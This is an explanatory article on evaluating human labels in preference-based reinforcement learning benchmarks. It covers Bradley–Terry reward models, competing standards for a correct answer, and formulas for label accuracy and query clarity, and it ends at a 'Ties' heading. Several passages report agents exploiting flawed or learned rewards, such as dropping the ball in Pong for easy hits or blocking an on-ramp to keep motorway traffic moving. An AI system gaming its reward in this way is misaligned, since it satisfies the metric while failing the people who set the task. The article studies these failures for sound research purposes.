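# Measuring human label accuracy and query clarity against a known reward in preference-learning benchmarks

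## Preference queries and why benchmarks use a known reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a computer agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, from people's choices between pairs of its behaviours. A person watches two short clips and says which is better. After a few hundred answers, the software has an estimate of what the person wants. Researchers usually test these methods on benchmark tasks that already have a written scoring rule, so they can check the person's answers as well as the agent's behaviour. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for choosing which clips to show, reports two measures of the answers. The query clarity ratio is the share of questions for which a person states a preference. Label accuracy is the share of stated preferences that agree with the scoring rule.

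### Rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives the state of its environment at each time step (for a robot, this might include joint positions and speeds) and takes an action, such as a set of motor commands. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

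One example is the cheetah task in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with set tasks (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018). The reward at each step is the two-legged runner's forward speed in metres per second divided by ten, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The highest possible return over a 1,000-step episode is therefore 1,000.

Most goals, unlike the cheetah's, don't fit in one line of code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula will often let the agent score well without doing what anybody wanted. They instead learn the reward from comparisons, using three processes that run at the same time. The policy acts and trains on the current estimate of the reward. The software cuts pairs of clips from the resulting behaviour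 and sends them to a person to compare. The third process refits the reward model, a neural network, to all the answers so far. A simulated one-legged hopper learned to do backflips from 900 answers, collected in under an hour.

### Segments, queries and answers

A segment is a short clip of behaviour, stored as a sequence of states and actions. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, uses segments of 50 steps on Control Suite tasks and 25 steps on robot-arm tasks. On screen, a segment usually lasts one or two seconds. A query is a pair of segments, and the labeler is whoever answers it. The two segments generally start from different states, so one may start with a robot moving at full speed and the other with a robot getting up from a fall. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues told their labelers to ignore how the agent got into its situation and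 judge only what happens in the clip.

The labeler can give four answers: the first segment is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or no comparison is possible (a skip). In the 2017 experiments, labelers pressed "tie" when both clips looked about the same and "can't tell" when they could not follow a clip or found it hard to evaluate. A tie counted in the training data as half a vote for each clip, while queries answered "can't tell" were left out.

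Later work does not always separate ties from skips. In the setup of Mu and colleagues, labelers skip pairs that are too similar to compare, and reward learning excludes those pairs, so a query that a 2017 contractor would have marked as a tie has no effect on the reward model. *PrefO2O* (2026) has a label for indifference but no separate label for a skip. The same labeler watching the same clips could therefore produce different clarity figures under different conventions, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which convention each paper follows.

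### From answers to a reward model

The answers are choices, while the agent needs a number at every step. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat R(A)$ for the sum of the reward model's outputs over the steps of segment A. The predicted probability that the labeler prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

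The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two sums. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means finding outputs under which the recorded answers are as unsurprising as possible. The cross-entropy loss measures the surprise. For one query it is

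$$L = -\left[\, y_A \ln P(A \succ B) + y_B \ln P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ encode the answer: 1 and 0 if the labeler chose A, 0 and 1 for B, one half each for a tie. Training lowers the total over all the queries that have an answer.

Take two 50-step segments of the cheetah. In A it runs at a steady 4 metres per second, earns 0.40 a step and ends with a segment return (the sum of the benchmark's own reward over the segment) of 20. In B it runs at 3.8 metres per second, earns 0.38 a step and ends with 19. The return difference is 1. A reward model that had recovered the benchmark's reward exactly would predict a preference for A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. The loss then depends on the answer:

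| Labeler's answer | $y_A$, $y_B$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1, 0 | 0.313 |
| B is better | 0, 1 | 1.313 |
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.813 |
| Skip | none | query dropped |

After the answer "A", a training step raises the predicted sum for A and lowers the one for B, in proportion to 0.269, the gap between the predicted probability of A (0.731) and 1. After the answer "B", it does the reverse, in proportion to 0.731. A tie moves the prediction towards one half, and even a perfect fit to a tie leaves a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that games with many ties therefore have a high minimum loss, so the raw loss is a poor measure of fit unless the share of ties is known.

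If B slows to 3 metres per second, its return falls to 15 and the predicted probability of "A" rises to 0.993. A correct answer then gives a loss of 0.007, while accidentally answering "B" gives a loss of 5.007, roughly 750 times as much. Christiano and colleagues argue that people's error rate does not shrink to zero however large the difference in return becomes, so they assume a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random. This replaces $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$ and reduces the loss from the accidental answer to 2.88.

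Only the difference between the sums enters the formula. A model that gave the first pair 120 and 119 would make the same prediction as one that gave 20 and 19, and adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predictions as long as the segments have equal length. Choices also provide little information about the size of the difference. Ibarz and colleagues note that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same answer as rewards of 10 and 100. Any comparison between a learned reward and the benchmark's reward therefore has to allow for a shift and a change of scale.

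Adding up reward over a clip also assumes that people judge the clip by its total reward. *SP3O* (2026) observes that most of the literature makes this assumption, although people's preferences also depend on how good the clip's final moment is.

### Why the test tasks already have a reward

Preference-learning methods are meant for tasks whose reward nobody can write down, which also means that nobody can mark the answers. Where a reward function existed, Christiano and colleagues hid it from the learner and measured how much reward the trained agent earned. Where none existed, as with the backflip, they could only show videos, and they conceded that this was "the situation where our approach would be practically useful".

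To hide the reward, the researchers blacked out the score in the Atari games and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. They also suppressed the signal that an episode had ended, because ending an episode whenever a robot falls gives it a hint about falling. They removed the penalty on large motor torques from the robot tasks because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

Lee and colleagues explain that B-Pref relies on a known reward because nobody has access to a person's own reward function. If someone prefers clip A, researchers have no independent record of what that person values to check the choice against. So Lee and colleagues took four tasks that already had a reward, two walking tasks from the Control Suite and two robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called Meta-World, and used that reward in place of the person's wishes. B-Pref also uses a script to answer the queries based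 on segment returns, which makes experiments fast. When people answer instead, researchers can check their answers against the same hidden reward. Mu and colleagues did this with labelers who compared clips of a robot arm turning a dial, a robot arm hammering a nail, and a walking robot.

The benchmark's reward is usually called the ground-truth reward, although it is correct only by definition, because someone wrote it. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50 tasks in Meta-World have had two sets of hand-written rewards. The second set at some point overwrote the first, so published results used different rewards and were not comparable. On the pick-and-place task, the older reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success, while the newer one runs from 0 to 10. A return difference of 100 over 50 steps is therefore a fifth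 of the whole range under the newer reward and a tiny fraction of it under the older. The two sets also follow different designs, so they may rank two clips differently. Label accuracy on Meta-World should therefore be reported with the reward version.

Generating answers from a known reward is still standard. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) generates noisy answers from a ground-truth reward, using the five kinds of error that B-Pref introduced. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only a script that always picks the segment with the higher summed reward. The paper also reports an experiment with crowd-sourced answers from real people, in which no method predicted the answers well and choosing queries by the model's uncertainty never beat choosing them at random. The answers came from many labelers, which the method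 does not model, so it might still work with a single careful person. But the result shows that success with a script is weak evidence of success with people.

### Three kinds of agreement

A labeler, a reward model and a ground-truth reward can be compared in three pairs, and it is easy to compare one pair and draw a conclusion about another.

- Labeler and ground truth: does the labeler choose the segment with the higher segment return? Label accuracy measures this.
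- Reward model and labeler: does the model predict the answers the labeler gave? The loss measures this, preferably on answers held back from training.
- Reward model and ground truth: does the learned reward value behaviour as the written one does? This takes a direct comparison of the two functions.

Suppose a labeler answers ten cheetah queries and prefers runs in which the back stays level. The labeler picks the run with the more level back in all ten queries, but that run is also the faster one in only four. The reward model learns to favor a level back and reproduces all ten answers. On those queries, it agrees with the labeler 100% of the time and with the ground truth 40% of the time, the same as the label accuracy. The training loss is low because the model fits the labels, so it doesn't show that six of them are wrong.

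In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the labeler's preferences sometimes differed from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout, the labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball for an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler penalized deaths, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

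A learned reward can be wrong even when every label is correct. Suppose that in every clip the faster cheetah also leans further forward. The labeler answers every query correctly, but the model learns to reward leaning, and an agent trained on that reward may topple over. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) documents failures of this type, which noisy labels made worse. The learned reward looked close to the true one on the training data, but optimizing it led the agent to behaviour outside that data, where predicted reward was high and true reward was low.

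A reward model can also fit its labels poorly and still produce a good agent. When a script answered the preference queries in Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues measured a loss more than four times its floor, the worst fit of their nine games. Points in Enduro accrue continuously with speed, so the script labeled one clip as better even when the two differed by a single point, and the model could not reproduce those labels. It did learn the events that matter, such as crashes. Its predicted reward tracked the score closely, and the agent played well.

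An answer can disagree with the ground truth because the labeler made a mistake or because the labeler wants something other than what the benchmark rewards. Label accuracy counts both as errors. Ibarz and colleagues separated the two by adding random mistakes to the script's answers. Their human labelers made mistakes at a rate of 5% to 10%, and at that rate the scripted runs performed much worse only in Montezuma's Revenge. A difference in aims is therefore the likelier explanation for the results in Pong and Breakout.

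Training can even benefit when people's aims differ from the hidden reward. For a four-legged robot called Ant, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prioritize standing upright over speed. The agent trained on those answers earned clearly more of the hidden reward than agents trained on the script's error-free answers, though the human result comes from a single run. Some of the human answers that helped would presumably have counted as wrong when checked against that reward.

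## Deciding which answer counts as correct

A benchmark's reward function gives one number per step, but a labeler compares whole segments, so the evaluator has to choose a rule for turning step rewards into a correct answer for each pair. Summing the rewards over each segment is the usual rule, but there are others. Whether people made mistakes when they preferred an upright Ant to a fast one depends on which rule the evaluator uses. The evaluator should choose it before the first query, because someone who has already seen the labels can pick the rule that makes the labelers look best.

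### Five possible standards

| Standard | The better segment is the one with | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | the higher segment return | the logged rewards |
| Discounted sum | the higher return when later steps count for less | the rewards and a discount factor |
| Regret | the smaller loss compared with optimal behaviour | the value of the start and end states |
| Task progress | more movement towards the goal, such as a cube ending nearer a hole | a measure of progress for each task |
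| Final success | the task completed | a test for completion |

The discounted sum multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward on the last of 50 steps counts 0.61 times as much as the same reward on the first. The two sums can therefore rank a pair of segments differently when one earns its reward early and the other earns it late. Discounting makes sense for an agent that trains with it, but it is a doubtful model of a person. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that nobody can observe a labeler's discount factor, and that psychology and economics research has found that people do not usually discount in this way.

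Final success is the easiest standard to defend, but it is the least useful for short clips. Most one-second clips of a robot arm end with the task unfinished, so nearly every query is a tie.

### Regret

Regret needs one more quantity. The value of a state, written $V^*(s)$, is the most total reward an agent can expect to collect from that state onwards if it acts optimally. In a deterministic task, where an action in a given state always has the same result, the regret of a segment is

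$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\,\text{segment return} + V^*(\text{end})\,\right]$$

The bracketed term is the reward the agent collected during the segment plus the most it can still collect afterwards. Subtracting this sum from the starting value gives the regret, which is the reward the agent lost through suboptimal actions. Regret is 0 if every action in the segment was optimal and positive otherwise.

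Suppose a van on a grid gets a reward of −1 for each move, except the move that reaches its destination, which earns 50. Two three-step segments, A and B, both start 11 moves from the destination, where the value is 40 (ten moves at −1, then the 50). The van drives towards the destination in A, ending at a value of 43, and away from it in B, ending at 37.

| | Segment return | Start value | End value | Regret |
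|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 40 | 43 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |
| B | −3 | 40 | 37 | 40 − (−3 + 37) = 6 |

The segments tie on summed reward, so a skip is reasonable and an answer of "A" can't be marked right or wrong. The query is easy if we judge by regret instead. Putting the regrets into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the returns gives "A" a predicted probability of 0.998, so by this measure a labeler who skips the query has missed an obvious difference.

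The standards can also give opposite answers. If a coin worth 1 is added to B's route and the state values stay the same, B's return rises to −2 and its regret falls to 5, so B wins by summed reward but A still wins by regret. Knox and colleagues give another example, in which one car speeds towards a brick wall while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher return over the clip because the scrape lowers the second car's return, while the first car's crash comes after the clip ends.

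The same conflict arises when a query pairs a cheetah running at nearly full speed with one getting up from a fall. The runner has a much higher summed reward. But if the fallen cheetah gets up as well as its body allows, its regret is zero, and the runner has higher regret if it could have gone a little faster. Telling labelers to judge only what happens in the clip doesn't settle which cheetah they should prefer.

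### Which standard people follow

Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery task on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of +50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either event ends the episode. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, while coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, explained the rewards as dollar amounts and had them drive the delivery van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The analysis left out the "can't tell" answers.

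Knox and colleagues removed 58 of 143 people for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a segment that included hitting a sheep to one that didn't. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences. The researchers then used the true reward to predict these preferences under each assumption about how people choose. They fitted a scale factor and measured the loss on held-out answers. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability for the recorded answer ($e^{-\text{loss}}$).

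| Assumption | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Fitted mix of return, start value and end value | 0.548 | 0.58 |

Regret's loss is 0.120 lower than a coin flip's, and summed reward's is 0.073 lower. Neither predicts individual answers well, although part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because every "same" answer adds at least 0.693. Exact regret would give the segment return, end value and start value weights of equal size, while summed reward would give the two state values zero weight. In the fitted mix, the end value had almost as much weight as the segment return (0.94 to 1), and the start value had about half as much (0.53). So these labelers cared about where the van ended up, but they only partly corrected for where it began.

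Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to prefer the segment with the larger improvement in state value, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

The size of regret's advantage is specific to this experiment. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two standards disagree, so the gap in loss would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pairs. The subjects had also just driven the van themselves, which may have encouraged them to think about the rest of the trip. On the other hand, the researchers designed the task so that bad moves are easy to spot and the best route is hard to find, which makes it harder for regret to describe people's choices well. People watching a simulated cheetah may not judge state values as well as people looking at a map. But the result is enough to reject the idea that summed reward is a neutral default.

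### The effect on learned rewards

Knox and colleagues also fitted a reward function to the human answers under each assumption, computed the best policy for it and measured that policy's return under the true reward. They scaled the returns so that a policy that moves at random scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. With all 1,812 answers, both assumptions gave policies that scored above 0.9. When they split the answers into 20 or more training sets of about 90 answers or fewer each, the regret assumption gave policies above 0.9 more often.

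The gap was much larger with only the 1,437 answers from the first stage of data collection. The regret assumption scored 0.999 and the summed-reward assumption scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random. This gap arose because both segments in a first-stage pair always had the same number of moves before the task ended, so it doesn't prove that people judge by regret. When the lengths match, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the summed-reward predictions, as the previous section explained. Adding 2 per step changes the reward for a move from −1 to +1, and the best policy is then to drive around forever without delivering anything.

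The researchers fixed this in a second stage by adding pairs in which one segment ends early. When they removed only those pairs, the score went back to −12.7. The failure comes from using the summed-reward formula in tasks that can end at different times, and it would threaten training even if every labeler added up rewards perfectly. The constant does no harm where every episode has the same length, as in the 1,000-step cheetah task.

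*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but the software assumes they answered by summed reward. The model then learns something close to the optimal advantage, which is how much each action loses compared with the best one available, and treats it as a reward. An evaluator who compares that model with the benchmark's reward may find a large difference even though the labelers answered carefully and the training worked.

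### Luck, beliefs and the wording of the question

When a task involves chance, a good decision can have a bad outcome. Knox and colleagues use a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that yields either a prize or −10, with equal probability. When the prize is 11, the gamble yields 0.5 on average, so it is optimal. If the agent gambles and loses in one segment and plays safe in another, the safe segment has the higher summed reward, 0 against −10. The full definition of regret compares the value of each state with the expected return of the action taken there, which removes the effect of luck. The gamble then has a regret of 0 and the safe action a regret of 0.5, so the segment with the losing gamble is the correct answer.

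Many people would disagree with that verdict. Their judgment fits another standard, change in expected return, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats as separate from regret. It applies the deterministic formula to what actually happened, so bad luck lowers a segment's score. In deterministic tasks, it ranks segments the same way regret does. In this example, the lost gamble scores −10.5 and the safe action scores −0.5.

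Other proposals differ in what they assume the labeler knows. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses the bootstrapped return, which adds the labeler's own estimate of the end state's value to the segment return and ignores the start state. Under this model, a person can want exactly what the benchmark rewards and still give the "wrong" answer because of a mistaken belief about what will happen next. *SP3O* proposes a model between summed reward and regret. Its labeler has to understand how the policy on screen tends to behave but doesn't have to know what optimal behaviour would be. This requires less knowledge, but the correct answer can change as the policy changes.

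The wording of the question influences which standard people use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed three groups of nine people the same pairs of delivery-task paths, but asked each group a different question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret, possibly because answers to the plain question were already fairly close to it. Training labelers to apply a particular standard had stronger effects. An evaluator who plans to mark by summed reward should therefore at least avoid asking which robot is behaving more sensibly.

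### When the standards agree

For deterministic tasks, some algebra shows where the two main standards part. Write $\Delta V$ for a segment's end value minus its start value, and $R$ for its segment return. Then

$$\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A) = \left[R(A) - R(B)\right] + \left[\Delta V(A) - \Delta V(B)\right]$$

If the second bracket is zero, the regret gap equals the return difference and the choice of standard makes no difference. This happens when both segments start in the same state and either end in the same state or run to the end of the task, after which there is no further reward. If the bracket is small compared with the return difference, the regret gap differs from the return difference, but the correct answer stays the same.

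*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses this agreement to avoid computing regret when simulating labels for tasks such as setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and controlling traffic. The paper argues that labels for short segments should follow regret, because that is closer to how people judge, but computing regret in tasks with continuous states and actions would take an extremely large amount of computation. The script therefore compares whole trajectories by summed reward. The paper describes these trajectories as starting and ending in the same state, which makes the labels consistent with change in expected return as well. Labels that follow regret appear only as an assumption in one part of the theory, and the paper concedes that people may not judge full trajectories that way.

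When labelers compare whole trajectories, one answer about an insulin episode covers 5,760 time steps and gives almost no information about which of them mattered. Human labelers would also have to watch far more than a one-second clip. An evaluator who needs short segments can start both from the same state, which removes one source of disagreement, but the end states can still differ in value. Another option is to estimate $V^*$ with the value function of a well-trained agent, but errors in that estimate become errors in the answer key.

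### Rewards that do not express the task

All of these calculations assume that the benchmark's reward describes the task's purpose. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, found a case where it may not. Their method replaces the human labeler with a vision-language model, which receives a one-sentence goal and two images of the scene and chooses the image that better fits the goal. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents on labels computed from the reward supplied with each task, and expected these agents to set an upper limit on performance.

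On Sweep Into, a Meta-World task in which a robot arm sweeps a cube into a hole in the table, the agent trained on the AI model's labels succeeded more often than the agent trained on the ground-truth labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that the supplied reward caused this, because it includes a term for grasping the cube, and the arm can push the cube into the hole without grasping it. The AI model's instruction mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole. This explanation fits the result but is unconfirmed. A direct test would be to remove the grasping term, recompute the ground-truth labels, train again and check whether the gap closes.

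The grasping term is an example of reward shaping. If the agent were rewarded only when the cube dropped into the hole, it would have almost nothing to learn from early in training, so benchmark designers add rewards for steps that usually lead there, such as reaching for the cube or holding it. These added rewards can guide the agent to the goal over a full episode, but over one second they can outweigh the goal itself.

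Suppose a reward gives up to 1 per step for how close the cube is to the hole, plus 0.5 for each step in which the gripper holds the cube. In segment A, which lasts 25 steps, the arm holds the cube still at a closeness of 0.2. In segment B, it pushes the cube steadily from a closeness of 0.2 to 0.8 with a closed gripper.

| Standard | A | B | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 25 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 17.5 | 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 | A |
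| Task progress | 0 | +0.6 | B |
| Final success | no | no | tie |

Nearly anyone who knows the goal would choose B, but measuring label accuracy by summed reward would count that choice as an error, and the fairly large return difference would make the error look careless. Some forms of reward shaping change segment returns without changing which policy is best, so a reward can be good for training agents and still be a poor standard for judging labels on short clips.

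Wang and colleagues use three standards. They grade the AI model's answers against the supplied reward, group the queries by the difference in task progress, and judge the Meta-World agents by success rate. They note that the supplied reward is a shaped version of task progress. An answer that picks the image with the cube much nearer the hole can therefore count as incorrect, even in the group where progress differs most.

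A reward can also miss the task for reasons other than shaping. The reward-repair experiments start from rewards that people wrote in good faith or that a benchmark designer built to fail. One such reward is the average speed of all vehicles near a motorway junction, and the best policy under it makes the automated cars block the on-ramp so that the motorway traffic keeps moving. If that reward were the answer key, a labeler who preferred to let cars merge would score badly. Researchers can see the mistake because these benchmarks include a second reward that expresses the real objective, but most benchmarks have only one reward.

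A single number can also hide a conflict between aims. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) considers a labeler with several aims, such as speed and safety in driving. If one segment is faster and the other safer, refusing to choose can be rational. A benchmark that adds the two aims with fixed weights still produces a winner, possibly with a large return difference, so the refusal looks like inattention. Drago and colleagues treat such refusals as information about where the aims conflict, and separate them from refusals caused by an unclear clip or a confused labeler. An evaluator can look for these conflicts by logging each reward term separately and flagging the queries on which the terms favor different segments.

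### Labeler error or the wrong standard

A label that disagrees with the answer key may be a mistake, or it may be a sensible choice by a standard the key doesn't use. A single disagreement can't show which, but a set of labels often can if the evaluator scores them against more than one standard. This requires saving the reward terms at every step, the start and end states, a measure of progress and whether the task succeeded.

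The most useful check is to rescore the same labels under several standards and look separately at the queries where the standards agree. For example, summed reward and regret might pick the same segment in 70 of 100 answered queries and opposite segments in the other 30.

| | Queries | Answers matching summed reward | Answers matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agree | 70 | 63 | 63 |
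| Standards disagree | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 84 |

The same answers are 72% accurate by summed reward and 84% accurate by regret. The 7 misses in the top row are the best evidence of plain error, because they are wrong by both standards. In the second row, labelers sided with regret 21 times out of 30. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, which suggests the labelers were not simply adding up reward. They weren't following regret exactly either, since strict followers with the top row's 10% error rate would have matched it about 27 times. A mix like the one Knox and colleagues fitted, with the start state counting for half, could produce this pattern, and so could higher error on harder queries.

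Rescoring also helps when comparing two groups of labelers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to rule out that their interventions had simply taught people the reward function better. They reasoned that better understanding should make a group's answers fit well under both summed reward and regret. Instead, in their main experiments, each group's answers fitted best under the standard that its intervention promoted. Similarly, if a new interface or set of instructions raises accuracy under one standard and lowers it under another, it has probably changed how people judge, and they may be no more careful than before.

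Repeating queries can also help distinguish slips from a different standard, since slips should vary while a different standard should produce the same "wrong" answer each time. A stable misunderstanding of the task would look the same as a different standard, so a comprehension test is still worth having.

Training an agent on the labels is a way to check them without an answer key for each segment. If labels with low accuracy against the key lead to a higher success rate than ground-truth labels, as may have happened in Sweep Into, that is a reason to suspect the key before the labeler. This evidence is indirect because success also depends on the learning algorithm and random variation between runs. It is also only as reliable as the benchmark's definition of success.

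None of these checks justifies replacing the planned standard with whichever one gives the highest accuracy. With five standards and a modest number of labels, one of them will look good by chance. The evaluator should report accuracy under the standard chosen in advance, alongside accuracy under the others, and state how many queries have different correct answers under different standards.

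## Computing query clarity and label accuracy

Once the evaluator has chosen a standard, each query has one of three outcomes: the labeler picks the better segment by that standard, picks the worse one, or skips. Write $R$, $W$ and $S$ for the number of right answers, wrong answers and skips, and $N$ for their total. In these terms, the two measures that Mu and colleagues report are

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{R + W}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{R}{R + W}$$

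The denominator of the second formula is an interpretation, because Mu and colleagues describe accuracy only as agreement between human labels and ground truth and don't state what they divide by.

### The choice of denominator

Suppose a labeler sees 100 queries, answers 60 of them and gets 51 right.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Query clarity | $(R+W)/N$ | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on answered queries | $R/(R+W)$ | 0.85 |
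| Correct answers over all queries | $R/N$ | 0.51 |
| Wrong answers over all queries | $W/N$ | 0.09 |

The share of all queries answered correctly equals clarity times accuracy, so it can't exceed clarity. Mu and colleagues report a clarity of 63.33% and an accuracy of 87.08% for one set of queries, so they can't have computed accuracy by dividing the correct answers by all the queries shown. They can't have given half credit for each skip either, since that would cap accuracy at 81.67%. They might have counted a skip on a nearly tied pair as agreement with the ground truth, but the simplest reading is that they divided the correct answers by the number of answered queries.

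Accuracy on answered queries indicates how far a researcher can trust a label in the training set. The share of all queries answered correctly measures what the labeling budget produced, since a skipped query still takes the labeler's time. Research on classifiers that can decline to answer uses the same two denominators. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes selective risk, the errors divided by the accepted predictions, from generalized risk, the same errors divided by all cases. In the example, these are 0.15 and 0.09.

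### When the labeler has to guess

Without a skip button, the labeler presumably gives the same answers to the 60 queries, 51 of them right, and has to guess on the other 40. If the guesses are coin flips, about 20 of them are right, for a total of about 71 right answers out of 100.

In general, write $c$ for clarity, $a$ for accuracy on answered queries and $g$ for the accuracy of guesses on queries the labeler would have skipped. Forced-choice accuracy is then

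$$F = c\,a + (1 - c)\,g$$

With $g = \tfrac12$, this rearranges to

$$F - \tfrac12 = c\left(a - \tfrac12\right)$$

Forcing a choice therefore multiplies the labeler's margin over chance by the clarity ratio. Here the margin falls from 0.35 to 0.21, although the labeler sees and judges exactly as well as before. Many different labelers would produce the same forced-choice figure:

| Clarity with a skip option | Accuracy on answered queries | Forced-choice accuracy |
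|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A forced-choice result alone doesn't identify which row the labelers belong to, so converting it into accuracy on answered queries requires knowing how many queries they would have skipped. This affects how *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) compares with *CLARIFY*, a paper by an overlapping team. *S-EPOA* reports how often human labels match the ground truth, and its labels record only which segment won, whereas *CLARIFY* let labelers skip queries. The match ratio in *S-EPOA* therefore corresponds to $F$ and the accuracy in *CLARIFY* to $a$, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, even though both papers used 1.5-second clips and in both the authors did the labelling themselves.

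The value $g = \tfrac12$ is also an assumption. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) argue that people comparing two stimuli, such as two patterns of different contrast, tend to favor either the first or the second when they are unsure. They also argue that mixing these guesses with real judgments makes it impossible to separate what people perceived from how they decided. In their simulations, adding an "undecided" answer gave more accurate estimates. In a preference benchmark, a habit of guessing "first" doesn't change the expected accuracy of pure guesses if the better segment comes first half the time, but it can still distort the reward model, and it makes labelers with the same habit agree more often.

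People may never guess purely at random, even when the evidence is weak. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compares two models of two-choice visual judgments. In the first, observers guess when the evidence falls in a middle range, and in the second, they always follow the evidence, however weak. The second model did better in 18 of the 19 sets of responses after a penalty for extra parameters, and in all 19 against a simpler version of the guessing model. If labelers of robot clips behave the same way, they would be right more than 50% of the time on some of the queries they'd rather skip. With $g = 0.6$, the example's forced-choice accuracy rises to 0.75. An evaluator can measure $g$ by asking, after each skip, which segment the labeler would pick if they had to, and storing that answer separately from the ordinary labels.

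### Two meanings of a clear query

A query can be clear because the labeler answered it or because its return difference is large enough. Mu and colleagues use both meanings. Their human experiments count answers, but for experiments without people they use a script that skips a query when the return difference is below

$$\epsilon \times H \times r_{\text{avg}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a segment, $r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average ground-truth reward per step in the dataset, and $\epsilon$ is a setting between 0 and 1. They then report the share of queries that clear this threshold.

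The threshold rises with the dataset's average reward. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, segments of 50 steps and an average reward of 0.16, the threshold is 4, so two cheetah segments with returns of 20 and 15 make a clear query. In a dataset of faster runs with an average reward of 0.30, the threshold is 7.5, and the same two returns are too close to make a clear query. *S-EPOA* instead applies its threshold to the returns of the whole trajectories that the segments come from. Two segments that look identical can therefore count as distinguishable because one of the robots fell over later in its trajectory.

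Cross-tabulating the queries by the two meanings of clarity gives information that a single clarity ratio omits. Suppose 70 of the 100 queries in the example have a return difference above the threshold.

| Return difference | Answered | Skipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 52 (47 right) | 18 | 70 |
| Below the threshold | 8 (4 right) | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 60 (51 right) | 40 | 100 |

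Clarity is 0.60 based on the labeler's answers and 0.70 based on the threshold. The labeler skipped 18 of the 70 decidable queries (26%) and stated a preference on 8 of the 30 undecidable ones (27%). These needless skips waste queries, while the unfounded answers add labels that are little better than noise. A labeler who answered all 30 undecidable queries and only 30 of the decidable ones would also have a clarity of 0.60 based on answers.

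Both names are accurate only if the threshold matches what people can see. If labelers got 80% of the below-threshold queries right, their answers would be well founded and the threshold too high. Skipping a query above the threshold can also be reasonable, for example when most of the return difference comes from a motor-torque penalty that doesn't show on screen. It's worth watching a few clips from each kind of error before blaming the labeler.

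### Ties

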